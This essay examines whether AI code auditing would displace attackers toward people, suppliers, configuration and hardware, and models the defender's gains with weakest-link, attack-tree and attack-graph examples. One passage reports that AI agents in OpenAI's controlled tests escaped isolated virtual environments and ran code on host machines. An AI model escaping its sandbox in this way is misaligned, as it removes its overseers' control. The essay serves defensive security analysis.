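# Will attackers turn to people, suppliers, configuration and hardware as AI hardens code?

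## What the displacement claim says and what a code audit can reach

Some software mistakes let an outsider do things the program's owner never meant to allow. Security engineers call such a mistake a flaw or vulnerability, and a working method of abusing it an exploit. Until recently, finding flaws in well-maintained software took scarce experts weeks or months. In 2026, AI models began finding them cheaply and in large numbers, and the same models help write the fixes. This practice, called AI code auditing, could make break-ins through code much rarer.

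Code is only one route to a target, though. The others run through people, suppliers, configuration (the settings that control who may do what) and hardware. These non-software routes need no flaw in the defender's code. An attacker can deceive an employee over the phone, for example, or find a storage folder that someone left open to the internet. Any route can give an intruder initial access, the first foothold in a network. Capable attackers, such as state services or leading criminal groups, have the skill, money and patience to choose among several routes. Security professionals disagree about whether such attackers would turn elsewhere once code became hard to break, and about whether an organization that hardened only its code, such as an AI lab, would still be safer.

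### Schneier's forecast

The security writer Bruce Schneier made the clearest recent statement of the claim in his April 2026 essay *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*. He optimistically supposes that AI models become good at both finding and fixing flaws, that developers run them routinely, and that new code ends up with no easily found flaws, perhaps with hardly any flaws at all. Even then, he argues, attackers would go after users, through social engineering (deceiving a person into granting access) or by stealing passwords and other credentials. They would also look for loopholes, which are things a system permits that its designers never foresaw. He calls this pushing attacks "up the stack".

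Schneier's claim is a forecast from experience, and he offers no data on attackers who changed course. It also depends on several things going well for defenders. He does not know how well AI tools will find flaws in commercial programs whose source code is secret, how much better AI will get at writing secure code, or how fast reliable patches will reach customers. He is also unsure how many subtle flaws will remain and whether attackers will learn to manipulate the defending AI models. If these things go badly for defenders, attackers have much less reason to turn from code to other targets.

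Schneier does not expect all attackers to abandon software. Much of the world's software is old, runs in cameras or industrial plants, and has no team to update it. He expects attackers to concentrate on such software where defenders can find flaws but cannot repair them. He also expects the well-hidden flaws that survive in better software to become more valuable, so that attackers hoard them as intelligence agencies do now.

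### Can code run out of flaws?

Bobby Holley, chief technology officer of Mozilla's Firefox web browser, argued later the same month that it can. In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, he says attackers have long had an advantage because a large program has more places to attack than its makers can check, and an attacker needs only one. Fuzzing, an automated test that feeds a program masses of odd input to make it fail, covers some parts of the code better than others. Experts find what fuzzing misses by reasoning through the source code, but there are few of them. An attacker could therefore put months of costly human effort into finding a single flaw and have a fair chance that the defender would miss it. Once a machine can find every flaw a person can, he argues, discovery becomes cheap for the defender as well, and the attacker's advantage shrinks.

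Holley also claims that the defects are finite and that defenders can find them all. He bases this on Mozilla's own tests, in which the model missed no category of flaw that people can find. It also found nothing that an elite researcher could not have found, which Holley takes as a sign that there are no further flaws that only machines can find. People designed Firefox in modules so that people could reason about it, and its complexity is limited. Holley qualifies his claim in a footnote, saying that flaws may multiply at least as fast as anyone can find them if AI comes to write more code than people can understand.

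Firefox is the best test of this so far. Early in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran Claude Opus 4.6 over nearly 6,000 files of the browser's code and sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs as a result, 22 of them security flaws, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). An early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of the 271 as high in severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its April releases, compared with 20 to 30 in a normal month in 2025.

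It is easy to read too much into those counts. Mozilla rates a flaw as high severity if normal use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger it and the crash looks dangerous. Its engineers generally don't build an exploit to check whether the flaw would work in practice. One such flaw is usually not enough to take over the browser, because Firefox relies on defense in depth, meaning that an attacker must defeat more than one layer of protection. Firefox runs each site in a sandbox, a walled-off process, and the operating system adds exploit mitigations, which leave flaws in place but make them harder to exploit. Mozilla has also moved some code into Rust, a memory-safe language that rules out most memory errors, but says it cannot stop all other work to rewrite decades of C++.

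Holley's title also uses "zero-days" loosely. Strictly, a zero-day is a flaw that someone exploits before a patch is public. Mozilla reserves its "critical" rating for flaws that are publicly disclosed or that attackers are known to have used, and it gave none of the 271 that rating.

In the latest figure, from November 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers used a new security model to find 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated high-severity, after several generations of AI models had already checked the browser. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that OpenAI's claims for the model have had little independent verification. The Firefox figure is better supported than most, since Mozilla rated the flaws itself and has shipped fixes for many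 of them.

This does not refute Holley, because a finite stock can still be large, and Mozilla had said in May that more remained. But it is evidence against treating the 271 as nearly the whole stock. The series also can't show whether the stock is shrinking, because each count came from a different model. Better evidence would be a second run of the same model, with the same effort on the same code, that found fewer.

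### From reading code to a patched machine

An AI audit is less mysterious than the figures may make it sound. Mozilla's version runs roughly as follows.

1. Engineers pick a part of the code, often a single file, and give it to a model with an instruction that amounts to "there is a bug in here, find it and build a test". Many such jobs run in parallel on temporary virtual machines.
2. The model reads the code and proposes a flaw, a sequence of events that would make the program misbehave.
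3. The model writes a test and runs it. If the program fails in a telltale way, for example by using memory that it has already released, the flaw is probably real. If nothing happens, the system discards the idea.
4. Engineers remove duplicates, judge severity, and write and review a patch.
5. Mozilla ships the patch, and users install it.

The test in step 3 made the method practical at scale. Mozilla's earlier audits used models such as GPT-4, which only read the code and produced too many false findings. Models still produce many false alarms, so in OpenAI's Patch the Planet program for open-source projects (software whose source code anyone may read), engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits review every finding by hand before a maintainer sees it. The maintainers decide which patches go in.

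Now that flaws are easier to find, the shortage is in the capacity to fix them. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. TechSpot (2026) reports that the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, now receives fixes for nearly 2,000 catalogued flaws per release, up from about 500 for several years before. Holley warned that many open-source maintainers lack access to the tools or the capacity to act on their findings, according to Jacobs in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*.

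Attackers can use a published patch to work out where to look, and anyone who has not installed it is open to an n-day, a flaw that attackers exploit after its disclosure. Mozilla keeps detailed bug reports private for months to protect users who are slow to update. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, endorsed Mozilla's optimism on the assumption that defenders can patch and get the patches to users quickly. This is far easier with a browser that updates itself than with a controller in a refinery.

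### What lies outside the code

The other routes differ in how much of them is written down in a form that a model can read.

| Route | Within reach of an audit | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Settings kept as files, such as cloud permissions and firewall rules | Settings that someone changed by hand on a live system |
| Suppliers | The source code of open-source components | A supplier's staff, accounts and internal systems |
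| People | Nothing | An employee whom an attacker deceives, bribes or threatens |
| Hardware | The software that runs on or controls the equipment | A tampered chip, a planted device, a stolen machine |

Configuration is the hardest of these to place inside or outside the reach of a code audit. Many organizations now describe their networks and permissions in text files, which a model can read as it reads a program, but faults in them are harder to confirm. A memory error can be confirmed by a crash, while a rule that lets a contractor read a storage folder runs without error even if the contractor shouldn't have access. The file usually doesn't record who should have access. Schneier's loopholes are hard to confirm for a similar reason. If a password-reset page accepts a birthday as proof of identity, the code is doing what its author wanted.

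A model that can probe a running system can find more than one that only reads files. OpenAI tried this on its own infrastructure, including the machines it uses to train its models. Help Net Security reports that in controlled tests, agents escaped from isolated virtual environments and ran code on the host computers. OpenAI responded by patching software and tightening network restrictions, which is a configuration change. This testing goes beyond a code audit, so a lab that buys only an audit can't count on similar findings.

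With suppliers, a code audit covers a component's code but not the company or volunteers who produce it. An audit can find an accidental flaw in an open-source library, but it does not protect the account of the person who publishes the library. If an intruder takes over that account or the machine that builds the finished program, customers may install something different from the source code that the model audited.

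A code audit can also check only part of a piece of equipment. Rob T. Lee of Dragos, a firm that protects industrial systems, described an AI model that was tested on a mock power plant and found two previously unknown flaws in engineering software for protective relays. The same model could not have told whether someone had opened a relay's casing and swapped a part.

A defense's coverage is the share of attack routes it makes harder. A code audit has low coverage because it addresses most of one route, parts of three others, and none of the last. But coverage doesn't account for how often attackers use each route. If most intrusions into an organization had come through code, a defense with low coverage could still have stopped most of them.

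### What counts as displacement

Criminologists call it displacement when offenders respond to an obstacle by changing their method, target, timing or type of offense. Suppose a group plans to steal a lab's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, through a flaw in the lab's remote-access software, but an audit removes the flaw. The group may instead telephone the help desk, posing as an engineer who has lost a password. It may use its original method against a smaller lab whose software nobody has audited. It may wait until the first lab installs a new, unchecked release. Or it may give up on theft and flood the lab's public service with traffic until the lab pays.

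Schneier describes attackers turning to users, which is a change of method, and to old, unpatched software, which is mostly a change of target. The difference matters to whoever pays for the audit, because a lab is safer when its attackers move to other targets, even if the world as a whole is not.

Hardening can also have the opposite effect to displacement, reducing attacks even on targets that got no new defenses. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits. Attackers who hear that a lab has hardened some of its systems may not know which ones, so they may leave its suppliers and staff alone too.

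By definition, displacement occurs only if attackers turn to other targets because code has become harder to attack. Deceiving employees is an old and common method, and attackers will keep using it whatever happens to code. Suppose an industry has 100 intrusions a year, 40 through code and 60 through deception. If audits cut the 40 to 10 and the 60 don't change, deception's share rises from 60 to 86 percent. That rise could be mistaken for displacement, although no attacker has switched to deception. Schneier notes that AI-generated fakes of a person's voice or face already make deception easier, so deception could also grow even without code audits.

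### Moving is not the same as winning

Whether attackers move to other targets is a separate question from whether the defender still gains. Arguments about AI and security often conclude that the defender gains nothing just because attackers move.

Suppose a lab faces 100 serious attacks a year. Attacks through code succeed 30% of the time and calls to the help desk would succeed 10% of the time, so the attackers all use code. An audit then cuts the success rate through code to 2%, and every attacker switches to the help desk. Displacement is complete, but the lab suffers 10 break-ins a year instead of 30 because the attackers' second choice works less often.

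If calls to the help desk would instead have succeeded 28 times in 100, the audit prevents only 2 break-ins a year. People who hold the weakest-link view, that a system is only as secure as its easiest remaining route, have this kind of case in mind. The audit can even leave the lab worse off. Suppose the attackers bribe an engineer instead, that this also works 10 times in 100, and that each success does four times the damage because the engineer stays in place for years. The 10 break-ins then do as much damage as 40 of the old kind. The attackers may have passed over bribery before because it was expensive or risky for them, which has little to do with how much it would hurt the lab.

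## Models of an attacker who picks the cheapest route

The weakest-link view fits in one line of mathematics. Give each route a cost, meaning what an attacker must spend to get in that way, and an organization's security is the lowest of those costs:

security = min(code, suppliers, people, configuration, hardware)

Cost here covers money, months of work and the risk of getting caught, and it includes failed attempts. If a call to the help desk costs $500 to prepare and works one time in ten, each successful break-in by phone costs $5,000 on average. The formula describes an attacker who knows all the costs, can use every route, and attacks whenever the prize is worth more than the cheapest route costs.

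### Four routes and one audit

Suppose breaking into a lab costs an attacker 2 units through code, 3 through a supplier, 4 through a person and 10 through hardware. (The example omits configuration, which would work the same way.) The attacker chooses code. An AI audit then raises the cost of breaking in through code to 20, so the attacker switches to the supplier, at a cost of 3.

By the formula, the lab's security has gone from 2 to 3. Most of the hardening is wasted, because an attacker who can get in through the supplier for 3 would not pay even 4 to get in through code. This is the pessimists' case in its simplest form, and changing one assumption at a time gives quite different results.

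| Change to the example | Cheapest route before the audit | Cheapest route after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 (code) | 3 (supplier) | The attack costs 1 more |
| A person costs 1, not 4 | 1 (person) | 1 (person) | No gain |
| The prize is worth 2.5 | 2 (code) | 3 (supplier) | The attacker gives up |
| The attacker can use only code | 2 (code) | 20 (code) | The attacker gives up unless the prize is worth more than 20 |

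If attacking through a person costs only 1, the attacker was already avoiding code, so the audit neither displaces nor prevents the attack. With a prize of 2.5, the same small rise in the attacker's cost from 2 to 3 ends the attack. With a prize of 50, it would only cut the attacker's profit from 48 to 47. The last row fits a gang that buys ready-made exploits and doesn't know how to bribe an engineer. Estimating how many attackers are that reluctant to switch requires breach records.

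A real target faces a mix of attackers. Suppose ten attackers all find code worth attacking at a cost of 2. Three can use any route but value the prize at less than 3. Two can use only code and value the prize at less than 20. The other five can use any route and value the prize at more than 3. After the audit, only those five attack, all through the supplier. The lab now has half as many attackers as before, even though every attacker who could still profit has switched routes.

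### When nobody knows which route is weakest

The example also takes for granted that the lab knows its own costs, which few organizations do. Suppose instead that a lab has two routes, and each costs an attacker either 1 or 5, with equal chance and independently of the other. The attacker finds out which is cheaper before choosing. Both routes turn out strong one time in four, and then the attacker pays 5. Otherwise the attacker pays 1. The expected minimum is

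¼ × 5 + ¾ × 1 = 2

Now the lab closes one route completely, without knowing whether it was a weak one. The attacker is left with the other, which costs 1 or 5 with equal chance, or 3 on average. So partial coverage raises the expected cost by half. It also stops some attacks. If the prize is worth 3, an attack pays in three cases out of four before the closure and in two out of four after it.

Closing a route helps less when many others remain. With *n* routes of this kind, the expected minimum is 1 + 4/2ⁿ, so closing one route of four raises it from 1.25 to 1.5, while closing one of two raises it from 2 to 3. A lab with dozens of poorly secured suppliers would gain even less from securing one of them.

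The gain from closing a route also depends on whether the two routes' costs are independent. If a company is careless everywhere or careful everywhere, its two routes always cost the same. The attacker then pays 3 on average whether one or both are open, so the company gains nothing by closing one. If exactly one route is always weak, the attacker pays 1 before the closure and 3 on average after it, so the gain is twice the original. Real organizations are probably closer to the first case, because the same managers set the budget for every route.

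The benefit of closing a route also depends on how well the attacker knows the routes. An attacker who can't tell them apart and picks one at random spends 3 on average, and closing a route doesn't change that. In this model, partial coverage helps most against attackers who scout well, because they can no longer pick the cheaper of two routes.

### Dikes, walls and free riders

The weakest-link idea comes from the economics of public goods, which everyone in a group enjoys no matter who pays for them. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a circular island where each resident builds a stretch of dike. The lowest stretch determines how well the whole island is protected from a flood, as Arce, Kovenock and Roberson (2009) recount in *Suicide Terrorism and the Weakest Link*.

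Hirshleifer asked how high each resident would build. Nobody gains by building higher than the neighbor with the lowest dike, so each resident does best to match the others, for example by building to one meter if they all do. Many outcomes are therefore stable, from no dike up to the height that the least interested resident will pay for.

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied this to computer systems that several parties maintain. He compared three ways in which their efforts, *x*₁ and *x*₂, might combine:

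- Total effort, *x*₁ + *x*₂, as when everyone's labor adds to the strength of a single city wall.
- Weakest link, min(*x*₁, *x*₂), as when the wall's lowest point decides whether the city falls.
- Best shot, max(*x*₁, *x*₂), as when a city has several walls and only the highest matters.

The probability that the system works rises with whichever of these quantities applies. Under total effort, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes all the effort, and the others free ride. Under the weakest-link rule, the party with the lowest ratio determines how much effort everyone makes. When parties differ in their costs, adding more of them makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable.

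Suppose a lab would pay for 20 units of protection, while its supplier would pay for only 3. If the weakest-link rule holds strictly, the lab should also stop at 3, and a thorough code audit wastes money until the supplier improves. Varian finds that, under the weakest-link rule, making a party pay for the other's losses whenever the system fails does not generally produce the right effort, but a negligence rule can. Under a negligence rule, a court sets a standard of due care, and only a party that falls short of it pays. A lab could write a similar standard into its supplier contracts.

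Unlike a flood, a burglar has costs and may decide that a break-in isn't worth the effort. Varian adds an adversary of this kind at the end of his paper. He compares the defender's cost per unit of effort, divided by the value of a working system, with the attacker's cost per unit of effort, divided by the value of breaking it. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter him. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make the greatest effort possible and the attacker keeps trying.

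Suppose each side pays 1 per unit of effort, the lab values its system at 100 and the attacker values a break-in at 50. The attacker gives up because its ratio of cost to value is 0.02, higher than the lab's 0.01. AI auditing should help the lab by lowering its unit cost, but attackers can use similar models to look for flaws. If AI cuts the lab's unit cost to 0.5 and the attacker's to 0.2, the ratios become 0.005 for the lab and 0.004 for the attacker, so the attacker resumes its effort. Varian's model covers only one route of attack, so it can describe the contest over code but not a switch to another route.

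### A defender who must hold every front

*Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) models a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. Even with an advantage on each front, the defender's payoff is zero if there are many fronts, and sometimes the defender's best choice is to surrender without spending anything. A defender with a payoff of zero may still stop some attacks, but on average does no better than by giving up, because the spending needed to hold all the fronts offsets the benefit.

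In this setting, removing a front is valuable because the defender can concentrate on the rest, as the model of terrorism by Arce and colleagues shows. The attacker wins a prize by beating the defense at any one target, the defender wins only by holding all of them, and each side pays for the forces it commits. The defender can profitably spend no more than a complete defense is worth and must spread that sum over all the targets, while the attacker can spend up to the full value of the prize on one.

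Leaving aside the special term for suicide attacks, the comparison comes down to a ratio:

relative strength of the attacker = number of targets × attacker's prize ÷ value of a complete defense

The attacker has the advantage when the ratio of the prize's value to the most the lab can spend per route is above 1. Suppose the prize is worth 10 to the attacker, a complete defense is worth 45 to the lab, and the lab has five equally exposed routes. The lab can spend up to 9 per route, so the ratio is 1.11. If an audit permanently closes one route at little cost, the lab can spend up to 11.25 on each of the other four. The ratio falls to 0.89 and the lab gains the advantage, even though four routes are still open.

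The attacker in this kind of game is also less predictable than the minimum formula implies. Arce and colleagues find that the attacker sometimes does not attack, and otherwise strikes only one target. In *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2017) had people play similar games in a laboratory. Under one set of rules, the side that committed more force to a target always won it. Attackers tended to choose a single target at random and hit it with a random amount of force, as theory predicts. Under the other rules, more force only improved the odds of winning. Attackers still struck only one target, although theory predicts an attack on every target. When the prize was worth more to them, they spent more and won more often.

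It makes sense for an attacker to choose at random when the defender is trying to guess the next move. If attackers always took the second-cheapest route after an audit, the lab could prepare for them there. But the targets in these games are all alike, so the results are a poor guide to choosing between a phone call and a tampered chip, where one may be far cheaper than the other.

### Why waiting for an attack can make sense

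Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore, who study the economics of security, put the contest into a sequence of rounds. They call their model the iterated weakest link. Each round goes roughly like this:

1. The defender decides which threats to protect against, knowing only roughly what each attack would cost.
2. The attacker, who knows the true costs, takes the cheapest route still open, provided it pays.
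3. The defender suffers a loss and learns which route was the weakest.
4. The defender chooses again, and the next round begins.

The model includes displacement, but displacement stops once the cheapest route left costs more than the prize is worth. In the four-route example with a prize worth 3.5, the attacker first uses code, which costs 2. After the lab closes that route, the attacker uses the supplier, which costs 3. After the lab closes that one too, the cheapest route left is a person, which costs 4, so the attacks stop. Two defenses are enough, and the lab never has to spend anything on hardware.

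A lab that knew all this would buy those two defenses immediately, but a lab that doesn't may do better to wait. Suppose it suspects five weak spots, each of which would cost $1 million a year to protect, but attackers can profit from only one of them. Protecting all five for five years costs $25 million. If the lab instead waits for a break-in during the first year, which does $2 million of damage, and then protects that spot for the remaining four years, the total is $6 million. Waiting still costs less if all five spots are weak and attackers use a new one each year. The lab then loses $10 million to break-ins and spends $10 million protecting each spot after it is attacked, for a total of $20 million.

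So an organization that leaves known weaknesses open isn't necessarily being foolish. But the argument holds only if the defender can survive the losses. If the one break-in does $30 million of damage, waiting costs $34 million and protecting everything from the start is cheaper. An AI lab might lose a copy of its model weights, which it can't get back. The lab also learns nothing from waiting if it doesn't notice the break-in. The example also assumes that a defense costs no more when the lab adds it late, which is often untrue of things like network design. In Böhme and Moore's model, the best strategy likewise depends on how well the defender can foresee attacks and how much of the cost it can recover when it upgrades later.

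In this model, a code audit can substitute for the lesson in step 3. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the iterated weakest link to secure software engineering, the practice of removing flaws before a program goes into use. In the paper's model, this work reduces the defender's uncertainty about vulnerabilities and raises the attacker's cost. An AI audit does both for code, so a lab can learn that its code is weak without suffering a break-in. The audit does not reduce the lab's uncertainty about whether its staff would fall for a fraudulent phone call.

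### Why attackers leave so many weak links alone

Most people on the Internet reuse passwords and ignore updates, yet most of them get through the year unharmed, which would not happen if attackers always found the weakest link. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that an attacker who targets huge numbers of people faces the sum of everyone's efforts, much like Varian's total-effort case. For example, a dog's name may open the occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

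In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley thinks it is absurd to say that the public at large must block every attack. If that were true, blocking all but one attack would be as useless as blocking none, and nearly every security measure would have no value on its own. There were about two billion Internet users at the time. Even with two million attackers, there would have been a thousand users for each, so most users could not have had a determined attacker of their own.

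Criminals who want money also have to make a profit on average, counting failed attacks and the cost of finding victims. Herley shows how hard the search can be. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the criminal needs one success in every 20 attempts to break even. The criminal must then find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among everyone else. Without one, the attack loses money even if there are plenty of suitable victims.

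For this reason Herley separates scalable attacks, which take barely more work as the number of victims grows, from attacks that take work on each victim. A browser flaw can allow a scalable attack, because the same exploit works on everyone who visits a malicious page. Mass phishing, which sends the same message to many people, is also scalable, but a phone call that requires researching the victim is not.

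Suppose a browser exploit costs $1 million to develop and almost nothing to reuse, while a persuasive phone call costs $50 per person. The call is far cheaper against a single target, but across 100,000 targets the exploit costs only $10 each. If AI auditing removes the exploit, the mass attacker's cost rises from $10 to $50 per target, and many attacks stop being worthwhile. The attacker with one valuable target was probably using the phone already. The same audit could therefore cut the total number of attacks considerably but do little for the organization that worries most about them. AI that can hold a convincing phone conversation would make calls more scalable, so the total number of attacks would fall by less.

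These arguments are only limited reassurance for an AI lab. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, argues that an attacker who puts effort into each target needs value that is both visible and concentrated in a few places. A leading lab fits that description well because everyone knows which companies have the most capable models, so an attacker can find a worthwhile victim with almost no effort. Herley also limits his argument to attackers who want money, and considers the traditional view appropriate for systems that need very high assurance.

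One part of it does apply to criminals who target a lab. After stealing model weights, a gang still has to find a buyer or extract a ransom to make money, while a state service that wants the weights for its own use doesn't have to do either.

### Moving the effort saved on code

The four-route example left the lab's spending on suppliers, people and hardware unchanged. But if AI makes code security cheaper, the lab can spend the savings on those routes. Suppose it used to pay experts 6 units a year to search its code, and an AI audit does the job better for 1. Suppose also that each unit spent on another route raises the attacker's cost there by 1. The lab spends 3 of the 5 units it saves on its supplier, raising the cost of that route from 3 to 6, and the other 2 on its people, raising the cost of that route from 4 to 6. The attacker's cheapest route now costs 6, compared with 2 before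 the audit and 3 after the audit alone.

The two investments depend on each other. If the lab had spent 5 units on suppliers and people without the audit, the attacker would still have used code at a cost of 2, and the spending would have gained the lab nothing by this measure. A strict weakest-link view is therefore a poor argument against auditing code, because as long as code is the cheapest route, improvements elsewhere don't help until code improves too.

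Moving effort can raise the attacker's minimum cost even when the audit alone does not. If attacking through a person costs 1 and through the supplier costs 3, the 5 units can bring both routes up to 4.5, so the minimum rises from 1 to 4.5.

All of this requires real savings. *The Days Before Zero Day* describes a widespread belief that secure software engineering lowers total security spending, but adds that nobody had yet worked out its economics. AI auditing could also raise spending for a while, since people still have to fix what it finds. If a lab pays for those fixes by taking 3 units out of staff training, the cost of deceiving a person falls from 4 to 1. The cost of the attacker's cheapest route then drops from 2 to 1, which leaves the lab worse off than if it had never audited its code.

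Effort may also be less effective when it is moved to another route. An expert in memory errors won't necessarily be good at vetting suppliers, and some people will fall for a clever call however much training they get. If each unit of effort adds only 0.1 to the other routes, putting all 5 units into the supplier raises that route from 3 to 3.5. Most of the improvement then comes from the audit, not from moving the saved effort.

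### The costs that the models leave out

None of these models provides the actual costs of the routes. In the four-route example, the same formula gave results from no gain to complete protection, depending on the numbers used. To judge how well protected it is, a lab most needs to know the cost of the cheapest route left after an audit and the value of the prize to its attackers. Once breaking the code clearly costs more than some other route, it hardly matters whether it costs 20 or 200.

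Those numbers also differ from one attacker to the next. A state service that already has an agent at a supplier can easily use a route that might take a criminal gang years to open. The numbers also change over time, as when better voice fakes make people easier to attack while the lab is still working on its code. Controlled tests can measure some of them, at least for deception and hardware. The minimum formula also treats each route as a complete way in, so it needs changing for intrusions with several steps.

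When exact costs are unknown, Herley advises giving priority to attacks that are clearly succeeding. This works well for common crimes, where victims notice and report their losses. It helps much less against a rare, undetected theft by a state service.

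## Models of layered defense and intrusions with several steps

In the minimum-cost formula, every route is a complete way in, but many intrusions take several steps. A caller who persuades an employee to reveal a password may get little more than that employee's email, while the model weights are on machines the employee can't access. The intruder then needs a second step and probably a third. The intruder can take any complete path but has to succeed at every step on it.

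Security professionals use the word "chain" for two opposite things, which muddles the argument. In the saying about the weakest link, the chain is the defender's protections, and an attacker who breaks one link wins. The "kill chain" that Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin describe in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* is the series of steps in an attack, and the defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. *The Weakest Link Fallacy* rejects the saying because engineers never build a properly designed secure system as a chain, but give it spare strength, as they do a plane or a bridge. That describes good design fairly, but a particular lab may not have been so careful.

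### Attack trees

An attack tree breaks an attacker's goal down into actions simple enough to estimate. The goal is at the top, and the ways of reaching it branch out below. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such methods, credits the first tree of this kind to Weiss.

Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, explains the method with a safe. An attacker can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or install the safe badly in the first place so that it opens easily later. These are alternatives, so the tree joins them with OR. Overhearing the combination takes two things at once, because the attacker must listen in on a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination during it. The tree joins those with AND. Leaving out a few branches:

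safe open = pick OR cut OR install badly OR bribe owner OR (listen in AND owner speaks)

Once an analyst has a figure for each action, simple rules combine them into a figure for the goal. Schneier gives the rules for possibility and cost. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) lists several more.

| Figure | At an OR | At an AND |
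|---|---|---|
| Is the attack possible? | Yes, if any alternative is | Yes, if every step is |
| Attacker's lowest cost | The cheapest alternative | The sum of the steps |
| Least skill needed | The easiest alternative | The hardest step |
| Best chance of success | The likeliest alternative | The product of the steps |
| Defender's cost of blocking everything | The sum of the alternatives | The cheapest step to block |

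The last row gives the basic case for defense in depth. A defender has to deal with every alternative but needs to stop only one step of each sequence. The row on skill also matters, because a gang that can manage only an easy phone call can't carry out a theft that also requires a very hard exploit.

With these rules the cost formula becomes

security = minimum over all paths of (sum of the costs of the steps on that path)

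and the version with a single cost for each route is the special case in which every path has one step.

Schneier's safe example also illustrates displacement, using invented prices. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, the attacker spends $60,000 on thugs to threaten the person instead. The attacker has switched methods, but opening the safe still costs $40,000 more than before.

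### Paths through a network

Controlling one machine on a network often makes it possible to attack the next. An attack graph records these dependencies. In *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, Singhal and Ou (2011) give the example of an attacker at a workstation who wants full control of a database server. The attacker has three paths, two through a file server and one direct, and all three end by exploiting the same memory error on the database server. Fixing a flaw in the file server's remote-login program closes one path, while fixing the memory error closes all three, although the attacker could still use the database server with an ordinary user's rights.

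For this reason, Singhal and Ou warn against judging a network by how many flaws it has. A count like Mozilla's 271 can't show how many of the flaws are on a path an attacker would use, or how many paths include the same flaw.

They then attach a probability to each step. In one network, an attacker must break into a web server, with a chance of 0.2, and from there into the database, with a chance of 0.6. The whole path succeeds with a chance of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Next they add office computers. The attacker can now trick a secretary into opening a malicious page (0.8), exploit a flaw in the secretary's browser (0.9) and go on to the database (0.6). This path succeeds with a chance of 0.43, so the attacker is much more likely to reach the database through the secretary's computer than through the web server.

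But an attacker who starts by deceiving the secretary must still exploit two software flaws. If someone fixes the browser, the deception no longer helps the attacker. The probabilities are rough. Singhal and Ou convert a three-level rating of how hard a flaw is to exploit into 0.2, 0.6 or 0.9, and leave the chance of fooling the secretary to the analyst's judgment.

### A theft of model weights in three steps

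Suppose an intruder who wants a lab's model weights must deceive an employee, gain higher privileges on the lab's systems and then reach the weights. Each figure below is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Before the audit | After the audit | After the audit, using a misconfiguration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceive an employee | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Gain higher privileges | 0.5 (software flaw) | 0.1 (software flaw) | 0.3 (wrong access setting) |
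| Reach the weights | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Whole path | 0.06 | 0.012 | 0.036 |

The audit makes an attack that begins with a fooled employee 80% less likely to succeed, even though it doesn't make employees harder to fool. If the intruder can use a wrong access setting instead of the software flaw, the reduction is only 40%. The intruder has then moved from code to configuration, but the lab is still better off than it would be without the audit.

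Because the probabilities of the steps multiply, cutting any one of them to a fifth has the same effect on the chance that the whole intrusion succeeds. Training that cut the chance of deception from 0.3 to 0.06 would also bring that overall chance to 0.012. Which step to harden first then depends mostly on price, and AI has made the software step cheaper to harden.

The last column describes an intruder who tries only the misconfiguration. An intruder who can try both methods, each succeeding or failing independently, has a 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37 chance of passing the middle step after the audit, and a total chance of 0.044. If the misconfiguration was there all along, the same intruder's total chance before the audit was 0.078, so it fell by 43%, close to the 40% in the simpler case.

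Repeated attempts weaken the lab's position more. Suppose the intruder can make 20 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 71% before the audit and 21% after it, or 52% after it if every attempt uses the misconfiguration. The misconfiguration therefore removes more than half of the audit's benefit against a capable attacker who keeps trying, compared with half against a single attempt. Real attempts are less independent than this. An intruder who fails because the flaw isn't there will fail again for the same reason, and a failed attempt may alert the lab.

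### One failure that opens several layers

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct only if each probability takes the earlier steps into account, as Singhal and Ou define theirs. Testing each defense separately and multiplying the results gives a wrong answer when one event can defeat several defenses.

The usual culprit is a powerful credential. Suppose that one in ten of the employees whom callers deceive is an administrator, whose password opens everything up to the weights. For these, the second and third steps always succeed. The total before the audit is

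0.3 × (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1) = 0.084

and after the audit it is 0.041. The audit now cuts the total by 51% instead of 80%. Even flawless code would leave 0.03, because none of the attacks on administrators needed a flaw.

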